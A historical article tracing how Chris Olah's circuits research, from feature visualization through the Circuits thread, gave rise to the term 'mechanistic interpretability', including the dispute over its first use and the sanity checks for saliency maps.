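# The origin of the term "mechanistic interpretability" in Chris Olah's circuits research

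## Olah's work on visualizing neural networks before the term, 2017–2018

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say such work must deal with a model's internal parts and establish causes by intervention. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit the term to Chris Olah and place its first public use in a series of articles that he and colleagues at OpenAI began in March 2020.

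Before joining OpenAI, Olah worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. The later articles rely on tools from two papers he co-wrote there in 2017 and 2018.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture's pixels and puts out a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever". Between the two lie layers of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation that yields one number, its activation. It multiplies the activations of neurons in the layer before by weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

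$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of an earlier neuron, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights and constants over a large collection of labelled pictures until the scores are mostly right. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every picture. This distinction between weights and activations is the main difference between Olah's early papers and the later ones.

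Both early papers study GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a Google network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, meaning that it runs the same detectors at every position in the picture. The activations of one layer therefore form a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for position and one for the type of detector. All the copies of one detector share their weights and make up a channel, which Olah's papers often call a neuron.

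A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. Features grow more complex in deeper layers. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the first of the two papers, describes how features in GoogLeNet progress from edges to textures, patterns, and then parts of objects.

When Olah began publishing on all this, most people who wanted to explain an image classifier drew a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that most affected the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one as follows. Take a picture $I$ and the score $S_k$ that the network gives it for class $k$. For each pixel, at row $i$ and column $j$, find how fast the score changes as the pixel's red, green or blue value changes, and keep the largest of the three rates:

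$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training to work out how to adjust the weights. In a deep network the score is far from linear in the pixels, so the map describes how the score responds only for pictures close to the given one.

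Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in their saliency maps to fall on the object, and they tested this by entering a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs. Boxes drawn from the maps had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system's error rate was 29.9%, but it was trained to locate objects, while theirs was trained only on labels. A saliency map therefore shows roughly where in a picture the evidence for a label lies, but not what the network computed from those pixels.

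### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The same kind of derivative can also be used to produce new pictures, by repeatedly changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises some number in the network. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues used it to generate typical images of whole classes. In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) examined how to make the method work well on neurons in hidden layers, which lie between input and output.

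Olah and his coauthors presented feature visualization alongside attribution, their general name for methods such as saliency maps. Attribution identifies which part of a given picture was responsible for an activation, while feature visualization finds a picture that would strongly activate a given neuron. Terminology was still loose, and they noted that some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

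Their procedure for one neuron runs like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Shift, scale and rotate the image a little, at random.
3. Run the network on the result and read off the neuron's activation.
4. Compute how the activation would change with each part of the image.
5. Adjust the image a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then go back to step 2.

Steps 3 to 5 are gradient ascent. For most of the article's pictures the authors went round the loop 2,560 times. A common way to write the objective, found for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), is

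$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the activation to maximise, $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Gradient ascent does not guarantee the best possible image. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, it can find a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

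The penalty is a form of regularisation, which is where most of the difficulty lies. Without it, the method produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that nevertheless activates the neuron strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted the remedies into three families. The first penalises fine detail directly, for instance by blurring the image at every step, but this also removes real edges. The second requires the image to still activate the neuron after being moved around, which is the purpose of step 2. The third trains a second model on natural images and keeps the result close to what that model produces. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but one can no longer be sure which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

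For their own pictures they relied mainly on the random movements: shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees, and then a further shift of up to 8 pixels. In effect the objective becomes the average activation over random transformations $T$,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[a(T(x))\big]$$

with no separate penalty term. They also adjusted the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies instead of pixel by pixel, and this made the pictures both clearer and quicker to appear. They could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also steered it towards different images. Doubts of this kind have lasted. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the 2017 article among methods whose hand-designed constraints may bring in biases of their own.

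Searching a collection of photographs for those that most activate a neuron would be easier than generating pictures. The authors generated pictures because photographs mix up what causes the activation with things that merely accompany it, while a generated picture contains only what raised the activation. But a single generated picture shows only one extreme case. One neuron's picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The authors then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so dog fur seemed the better guess. Photographs broadly supported this guess. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

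The pictures generated for neuron 4e:55, number 55 in a layer called mixed4e, showed cats and foxes, but also cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They denied that these have some subtle property in common, because the generated pictures contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They called such neurons polysemantic. The 2017 article had already concluded that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. Nick Cammarata has since changed his interpretation of the evidence. In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he calls the cat-and-car neuron the most famous example of its kind and argues that the field misread its standard vision examples, because most of what looked like arbitrary mixing came from neurons extending what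 they already did to related cases.

Combinations of neurons are the obvious alternative if single neurons are the wrong units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treated any weighted mix of neurons in a layer as a direction in the space of possible activations, and they generated pictures for directions as they did for single neurons. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often made sense too, though less often than single neurons. They admitted they had almost no idea how to choose good directions.

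### Explaining one classification

Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which announced the second paper, said that the first paper did not show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The second paper, which has the same title as the blog post (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), addressed that question for one image at a time. Its interactive diagrams combined feature visualization with attribution and with matrix factorization, which summarises a large table of numbers by a few components.

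"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) uses a photograph of a Labrador retriever as one of its examples. For each position in the photograph, the user sees a row of generated pictures, one for each active neuron, starting with the most active. Many are recognisable as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The authors called this pairing of activations with pictures a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to verbal labels because labels lose detail. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Another view lays a grid over the photograph. Each cell holds a picture of what the network detects there, and the size of the cell shows how strongly. The cells show edges in early layers, and shapes and parts of objects in later ones.

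Attribution then connects these detections to the label. The authors used a simple estimate of how much neuron $i$ contributed to the score for class $k$:

$$\text{contribution}_{i \to k} = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial a_i}$$

A neuron's contribution to a score is its activation times the rate at which the score rises with that activation. The calculation resembles a saliency map's but applies to hidden neurons instead of pixels, so the user can check whether a floppy ear mattered for "Labrador retriever", whereas a saliency map could only rank pixels. Adding up the contributions at one position shows how much that part of the photograph mattered, and adding them up over one channel shows how much one detector mattered across the whole photograph. The user can point at a channel to see a heat map of where it was active, or click on it to see which channels in earlier layers contributed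 to it and which later ones it supported.

Both kinds of sum throw something away. The first loses which detector was responsible, and the second loses where. Showing every neuron separately would keep everything, but there are tens of thousands of them. Matrix factorization is the compromise. The authors flattened a layer's activations into a table $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looked for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

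$$A \approx P\,Q, \qquad P, Q \ge 0$$

Each row of $Q$ defines a group of channels that tend to be active together, and the matching column of $P$ records where in the photograph that group is active. This gives the user a handful of groups to examine. Factorizing the activations emphasizes what the network detected, while factorizing the contributions emphasizes what led to the label. The groups apply only to that photograph, so each new photograph needs a new calculation.

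Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that their methods had limits. They had found many neurons without a clean meaning, including some they already called "poly-semantic", and they knew of work suggesting that many attribution methods were unreliable. They were more confident about attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relation between neurons is close to linear.

### Activations without weights

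In that last case, the 2018 paper came close to studying the weights themselves. Between two neighbouring layers, in the simplest case, the rate at which an active neuron responds to an earlier one is the weight between them, so the earlier neuron's contribution is its activation times that weight, $a_i w_{ij}$. The diagrams use the weights to calculate these products but display only the products, for one photograph. If an earlier neuron's activation is zero on the Labrador photograph, its contribution is also zero, however large the weight, so someone studying that photograph would not learn that the connection exists.

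Feature visualization isn't tied to any one photograph, but it shows only the combined effect of all the weights between the pixels and the neuron. A generated picture full of curves is good evidence that a neuron responds to curves, but it doesn't show how the network builds a curve detector out of simpler neurons.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) later made the same distinction between studying activations and studying weights in *Visualizing Weights*, which Olah co-authored. They described the 2018 methods as tools for understanding activations, and applied those methods to weights. They believed that nobody before the circuits project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. The 2018 paper mentions "model parameters", a term that includes weights, but only when discussing possible future interfaces for acting on networks, for example by training them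 with human feedback on how they reach decisions. Olah first tried to read the weights themselves also in 2018.

Surveys now count both papers as part of the field's history. In 2026, Barez and colleagues described the feature visualization studies, together with the circuits work, as the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability, but neither paper contains the word "mechanism" or "mechanistic". The 2017 article discusses making networks "interpretable to humans" and understanding what neurons respond to. The 2018 paper aims to "explain their decisions", citing confidence in how networks will behave in the real world, the detection of bias, and scientific curiosity as reasons. It ends with hopes for human oversight and for "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". The closest either project came to the later idea was a question in the 2018 announcement, where Olah and Satyanarayan (2018)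 asked, "how do neural networks do what they do?"

New vocabulary did get attention in these papers. The 2018 paper's list of contributions records who coined "semantic dictionaries": Ian Johnson and Chris Olah.

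## What the texts of 2018–2021 show about the first use

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, introduced the word "mechanistic" to AI safety writing in 2018, the year Olah first tried to read weights. The center announced Filan's blog post, "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning", on 10 June 2018 (*Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018).

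In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan (2020) wrote that transparency should let developers tell, before deploying a system, whether it is able to cause human extinction and whether it might try. "The type of transparency that I'm most excited about is mechanistic," Filan wrote, adding that the method should rest on a trusted algorithm rather than another unexamined learning system. One reader doubted that this was practical, arguing that hardly anyone understands a laptop mechanistically, even though people design laptops to be understandable. The reader added that Olah's group had spent years on a single image classifier and was "maybe getting close to a mechanistic-ish understanding of it". Filan replied that only the developers need to understand the system, and that finding modules inside networks might keep the work manageable.

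So at least one person was applying a form of the word to Olah's work in a public discussion, though the noun there was "transparency". Olah and Filan also knew of each other's research. "Zoom In" thanks Filan, and Olah's slides from 2020 cite Filan's work on modules. None of these texts shows that Olah took the word from Filan, and it may have come from elsewhere. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers occasionally used "mechanisms" to mean the algorithm inside a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect this usage to the neuroscientist David Marr's work of the 1970s.

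### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues published "Zoom In" on 10 March 2020 as the first article of the Circuits thread. Distill set up the thread as a series of short articles, with comments from experts in neighbouring fields and an open Slack channel. The plan was to try to understand each of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons and its connections, one neuron at a time.

The essay makes three claims about neural networks:

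1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, and often to a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, often fewer than a dozen features in all.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

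Olah and his coauthors called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts the first two, but the third was badly wrong.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives uneven evidence for its three claims. For the first, that networks contain features people can understand, it cites thousands of hours of studying neurons, but acknowledges papers suggesting that networks mostly detect texture or that apparently meaningful neurons mislead. It calls the evidence for the third, universality, anecdotal. Olah and his colleagues had found curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture, in four well-known vision networks, but they had not yet compared whole circuits between networks. If universality turned out to be false, they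 thought circuits research could continue but would have to concentrate on a few important models.

The second claim brings in the weights. One of the essay's examples is a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The essay calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together.

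### How to read a curve detector

GoogLeNet's curve detectors are in an early layer called mixed3b. Each one responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and cruder curve detectors from earlier layers.

The connection between two such detectors is a convolution. The later neuron looks at a patch of 5 by 5 positions, so it has 25 weights for each earlier detector $k$, which form a grid $W_k$. Its activation at position $(x, y)$ is

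$$a(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \sum_{u=-2}^{2}\sum_{v=-2}^{2} W_k(u,v)\,a_k(x+u,\,y+v) + b\Big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ count steps away from the centre of the patch, $a_k$ is the activation of the earlier detector, and $b$ is a constant.

A grid of 25 numbers is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what the two neurons respond to. Once that is known, the reading goes like this:

1. Take an early curve detector with the same orientation as the later one. The large positive weights lie along an arc, in the shape of the curve itself, and the weights around them are slightly negative or near zero. The later neuron is looking for a small piece of curve at every point along a larger curve.
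2. Take an early detector with the opposite orientation. Now the weights along the arc are negative, so curves that bend the other way count against a detection.
3. Take an early detector that is slightly rotated. Its weights are often more strongly positive on the side of the arc that it lines up with better.
4. Move on to a later detector with a different orientation. The same patterns reappear, rotated by the corresponding angle.

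*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) works through the fourth step for four detectors at right angles to each other. The early detector in the same orientation excites each one, and the early detector in the opposite orientation inhibits it. Olah and colleagues chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is presumably less tidy.

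"Zoom In" says that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." This is slightly too strong, because the grids are not quite the weights that the network stores. GoogLeNet first squeezes the earlier layer into a small number of intermediate channels, and only then applies the 5-by-5 step. The authors multiplied the two sets of weights together:

$$W_k(u,v) = \sum_m V_m(u,v)\,c_{mk}$$

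Here $c_{mk}$ is the weight from detector $k$ to intermediate channel $m$, and $V_m$ is the grid from that channel to the later neuron. The product leaves out the step in between, where the network replaces negative totals with zero. *Visualizing Weights* includes a case where this kind of shortcut fails. Some neurons detect an object's boundary by a change between coarse and fine texture, in either direction. A fine-texture neuron two layers back excites such a detector in one situation and inhibits it in another. These effects cancel in the multiplied-out weights, so the two neurons appear unconnected.

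### Setting the weights by hand

"Zoom In" lists seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four concern only when the neurons fire, such as their responses to photographs and to drawn curves. The other three concern the circuit: how earlier neurons build the detector, what later neurons use it for, and whether a person can rebuild it.

For the last of these, they set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of how the detectors work. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his June 2020 slides for the computer-vision conference CVPR, Olah wrote that the job involved hundreds of neurons in five layers and a small Python program to fill in the weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed artificial curves to both the handmade and the trained detectors. The handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and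 orientations.

This is a much harder test than looking at the grids and finding them plausible. If the authors had misread the weights, a network built from their reading would probably have failed to detect curves. But the test shows only that the algorithm they described is enough to produce roughly the right behavior, not that the trained neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they left open that something other than a curve might occasionally activate the neurons.

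The CVPR slides describe a second kind of test, in which the group changes the network and checks whether it makes the expected mistakes. When they removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

### What the group called its work

The main text of "Zoom In" never uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". It refers to the "circuits agenda", to a possible "zoomed in" field of interpretability, and to a "cellular biology of deep learning". The word "mechanistic" appears only after the glossary, in the notes on contributions. According to these notes, Olah began trying in 2018 to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", and Nick Cammarata greatly increased the number of neurons that the group "understood mechanistically". In the first passage, at least, "mechanistic" clearly has to do with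 weights.

Other people had no settled name for the work either. When Evan Hubinger announced the essay by Olah and colleagues on an online forum, he called the work "transparency research".

At CVPR three months later, Olah opened by asking, "Can we reverse engineer neural networks?" On the next slide he noted that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to do this. He was already distinguishing his project from the rest of the field, but with the verb "reverse engineer" rather than a name for the project. To explain the verb, he showed a program whose variables all had names, such as `is_curve` or `is_dog`, but no definitions. Reverse engineering would mean filling in the definitions. This would take two hard steps, first understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. He said the group understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's neurons quite well.

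The comparison with software became more detailed over the following months. In December 2020 Olah and colleagues compared the rotated copies of a feature to a function that recurs throughout a program but that a programmer has to understand only once. *Curve Circuits*, in January 2021, begins by claiming to "reverse engineer a non-trivial learned algorithm" from a network's weights. *Visualizing Weights*, in February, compares a network to a large compiled program, with the weights as the "compiled assembly instructions" and the generated pictures of what each neuron responds to as variable names. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace Olah's comparisons between networks and code back to 2015.

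The word "mechanistic" also moved from the end notes into an article's main text, in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). Schubert, Voss and colleagues studied fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. After showing when these neurons fire, they promised "the mechanistic details of how they are both implemented and used". These details again concerned weights. Two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse, excite the detector on opposite sides, and the detector's orientation depends on how the weights arrange them.

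### The phrase itself

The earliest text known to contain the exact phrase is *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October, several months after the last Circuits article. Olah wrote it as part of a call for research proposals that Bergal and Beckstead were running for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. They posted it under their own names because they didn't want to commit him to answering comments, so a search limited to Olah's posts would miss it.

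Olah starts by distinguishing safety problems that people anticipate from those that nobody thinks to test for. In ordinary software, programmers catch many of the second kind by reading the code. If researchers could turn a neural network's weights into algorithms that people understand, they might catch such problems there too.

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" occurs three times. Olah first uses it when discussing CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP related to religion, disability, pregnancy and other sensitive attributes, and Olah takes this as a sign that "mechanistic interpretability can surface unanticipated concerns". He later recommends that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability study individual features and circuits, and near the end he asks for proposals on scaling it to larger models.

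He didn't define the phrase or draw attention to it. It may already have been familiar to him and the people around him, or he may have thought two ordinary English words needed no definition. His meaning is still fairly clear from the text. He wrote that research should "map neural network parameters to human understandable algorithms", and that its methods should have a plausible path to explaining a whole network. One standard he suggested for full understanding was to reproduce the network with handwritten weights, without consulting the original. He thought the work on curve detectors had roughly met that standard for a circuit of about 50,000 weights. The first article of the Transformer Circuits thread defined the term explicitly in December 2021.

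In order of date, the wording runs as follows:

| Date | Document | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Filan's blog post, announced by CHAI | "Mechanistic Transparency" (title) |
| 2020 | *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* | transparency that is "mechanistic"; in a reply, "mechanistic-ish understanding" |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues, "Zoom In" | "mechanistic implementations", "understood mechanistically" (contributor notes) |
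| June 2020 | Olah, CVPR slides | "reverse engineer neural networks" |
| December 2020 | Olah and colleagues, on equivariance | "reverse engineering a regular computer program" |
| January 2021 | *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | "mechanistic details" |
| January 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | "reverse engineer a non-trivial learned algorithm" |
| February 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | "compiled assembly instructions" |
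| October 2021 | Olah's text, posted by Bergal and Beckstead | "mechanistic interpretability" (three times) |

This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Saphra and Wiegreffe that the phrase was "first publicly used" in the Circuits thread. Slides by Wiegreffe (2024) date the first use to March 2020. The only passage Saphra and Wiegreffe quote from the thread refers to "mechanistic implementations" and doesn't contain the word "interpretability". They present it as the aim of the first article, but it comes from the contributor notes and describes what Olah had started doing two years earlier.

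The full phrase is also missing from the thread's front page and from the articles on equivariance, high-low frequency detectors, visualizing weights, branch specialization and weight banding. Including "Zoom In", six of the nine articles lack it. The other three are an overview of GoogLeNet's early layers and two articles on curves. Even a passing use in one of them would make Saphra and Wiegreffe right about the thread, though not about March 2020.

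A general web search and a search of preprints for the exact phrase found nothing from before October 2021. Neither search covers much speech or informal writing, where much of the circuits work took place. Before "Zoom In" came out, Olah presented its ideas in a keynote talk at the 2019 VISxAI workshop and informally at several research institutes. By January 2021, the project's Slack workspace for discussions had more than 600 members. After moving to Anthropic, Olah also gave a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He could have used the phrase in any of these places, or on Twitter, before he used it for Open Philanthropy.

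Biologists and medical researchers often speak of a "mechanistic interpretation" when they explain a result by the process that produced it. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" may well have appeared in a paper on drugs or cells long before 2018, but that would have no bearing on who first used it for neural networks.

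## Olah's own account of why he chose the phrase

Olah explained the name in two 2024 Twitter posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote with omissions in their reference list. In one, he wrote that he introduced the term to distinguish his work on circuits from much of the other work "circa 2018", notably saliency maps. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted such methods. When he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the term for the team's goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

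In the other post, Olah recalled that shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague who was put off by saliency maps told him matter-of-factly on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". He said he chose the name partly to persuade people who thought this way that his work was quite different and deserved "a second look".

He gave much the same explanation in a November 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said "we" started using the term to "draw that divide". He doubted that anyone had a principled way to make saliency maps, and said that even an accurate map would show only which parts of a picture mattered to the network, not which algorithm it ran on them. But doubts about accuracy had probably put his colleagues off saliency maps, and in October 2018 a group that included several Google Brain researchers published good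 reasons for those doubts.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else, or nothing. They turned this requirement into two tests.

In the model parameter randomization test, the researchers computed a saliency map for a picture, replaced learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact.

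For the data randomization test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until its answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorizing, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

If a map stays the same as the network is scrambled, it can't depend on what the trained network learned, because the scrambled network no longer recognises anything. Someone looking for a fault would see the same map for a working network and a ruined one. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

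Two methods failed, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation works like the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, except that it throws away negative values at every layer on the way back from the score to the pixels:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $R^{l+1}$ is the signal returning from the later layer, $f^l$ is the activation, and each bracketed condition is 1 if true and 0 if not. The resulting pictures are cleaner than ordinary saliency maps, but they hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies such a picture by a coarser heat map, also failed.

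The original method of Simonyan and colleagues passed the tests, and so did GradCAM, the coarse heat map, on its own. So these experiments don't justify dismissing all saliency maps, let alone all interpretability research.

Some methods gave a more awkward result. With "gradient times input", which multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's own value, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several rounds of scrambling. Yet the numbers behind the picture had changed. Once signs counted, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were gone. A linear model shows how this can happen:

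$$f(x) = w\cdot x, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = w, \qquad x\odot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = x\odot w$$

If the weights $w$ are random, the derivative alone is noise. The product on the right multiplies that noise by the image, pixel by pixel, so a viewer can still see the bird.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no training and no network. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. To see why, they worked out the derivative for a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

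$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\;w_{km}$$

Here $l$ is the network's output, $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights, and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the derivative is the same too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up on the map even if the filter is random. The researchers only suggested that something similar happens in deeper networks. Still, someone who sees the outline of a dog and knows that the network answered "dog" is likely to mistake the outline for the reason.

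Nobody has named Olah's colleague or tied the remark to this paper. But Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the paper among several that show growing skepticism at the time, and the paper thanks members of the Google Brain team for critical feedback. This makes Olah's description of the mood at Google Brain easy to believe.

### The tests since 2018

Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the verdict on Guided Backpropagation, arguing that the choice of pictures had distorted the result. If a picture contains only a single handwritten digit, a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A map of a random network may well highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps would then match even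 if the method were sound.

They designed tasks in which a trained network had to attend to a particular part of an image. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object the network had to name. In another task, they joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. That network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without the extra training covered both photographs.

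This shows that Guided Backpropagation's output does depend on the network, at least on such tasks. The finding is less useful for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, where a good network and a ruined one may still produce nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld also agreed that a method whose output doesn't depend on the network cannot explain it. They objected that the tests are too weak to choose between methods, since both Guided Backpropagation and the plain derivative passed on their tasks.

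*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) continued the criticism, objecting to scrambling from the output downwards, but researchers have kept using the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) presents them as a way to evaluate saliency methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the scrambling test to check the maps from a new image classifier. Passing has become something like a minimum requirement, though it doesn't show that a map is right.

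### How far to trust the recollection

Olah's posts date from about six years after the events, but he had told parts of the story earlier. In his 80,000 Hours interview he described his approach as "like mechanistic interpretability", which he explained as understanding a network as a mechanism, "or understanding what causes it to work". He then contrasted this with saliency maps. He said networks are so non-linear that it is very hard to ask rigorously which parts of an image mattered, so it might make more sense to judge saliency maps by whether they help users predict what the network will do. He wanted to judge his own work by whether its statements about the network are true and whether evidence could refute them.

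The interview probably contains the earliest known use of the phrase for neural networks. The host called an article from March 2021 "very recent" and said that Olah had led OpenAI's interpretability team until "last December", so the conversation probably took place some months before Olah's text for Open Philanthropy came out in October 2021.

Olah also mentioned the dismissive colleague in the interview, but in a different part of the conversation. He said the colleague, whom he respected, had called all interpretability research bullshit "many years ago". He guessed that skeptics were reacting to the field's confusion about what interpretability means. He connected the remark with his effort to make the circuits work rigorous, but not with the name, and he didn't blame saliency maps.

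Olah (2023) told the story again in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk that the AI safety organization FAR AI published that February. This time he described the colleague as someone he had worked with for many years. He still didn't say why he had chosen the name, but he explained the goal at length, again comparing a network's weights to a compiled program.

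By 2021 Olah was already contrasting mechanistic interpretability with saliency maps and telling the story of the colleague. He links the two only in the 2024 posts, where he presents the walk as "the motivating moment". He may have had no earlier occasion to explain the name, or he may have combined two real events into a neater story than what happened.

The contributor notes to "Zoom In", published four years before the posts, support his account of the date, 2018, and the link with weights, but they don't show that he was using the full phrase. The posts don't clearly date the phrase either. "Circa 2018" describes the work he wanted to set himself apart from, and he may have coined the phrase in his last months at Google or only after he reached OpenAI.

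In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability "first at Google, and then at OpenAI". Amodei knew the work at both companies, but he may be applying the later name to earlier work, since he was writing about a field that "has come to be known as" mechanistic interpretability.

Olah's account is hard to square with the main text of "Zoom In", which doesn't use the phrase even though the paper was an obvious place for one meant to win over skeptics. He probably used it in conversation, with colleagues and within his team, which would have left no trace in print. That would fit a story that begins with a remark on a walk, but so far nobody else who was there has confirmed it in writing.

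### Why "mechanistic"?

The posts explain why Olah wanted a separate name, but not why he picked "mechanistic" over, say, "algorithmic". Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the name comes from "causal mechanisms", which are functions in a causal model that turn causes into effects in a regular way. They cite philosophers on such mechanisms, and psychology experiments in which people preferred explanations that included the mechanism behind an event.

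From this they derive a strict definition, under which mechanistic research must find the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output in the representations in between. Showing that some activation tends to accompany a certain input would not meet this definition. Their example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". One part of the model searches for an earlier "A", and another attends to what came after it.

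Olah's 2021 explanation, "what causes it to work", gives this reading some support. In the same interview he praised generated pictures for separating correlation from causation. But Saphra and Wiegreffe cite nothing in which Olah or his group connects the name with philosophy or psychology. When he told Fridman that "we really want to get at the mechanisms", he immediately restated this as getting at algorithms. He seems to have used "mechanism" as an engineer would, to mean how a machine works inside.

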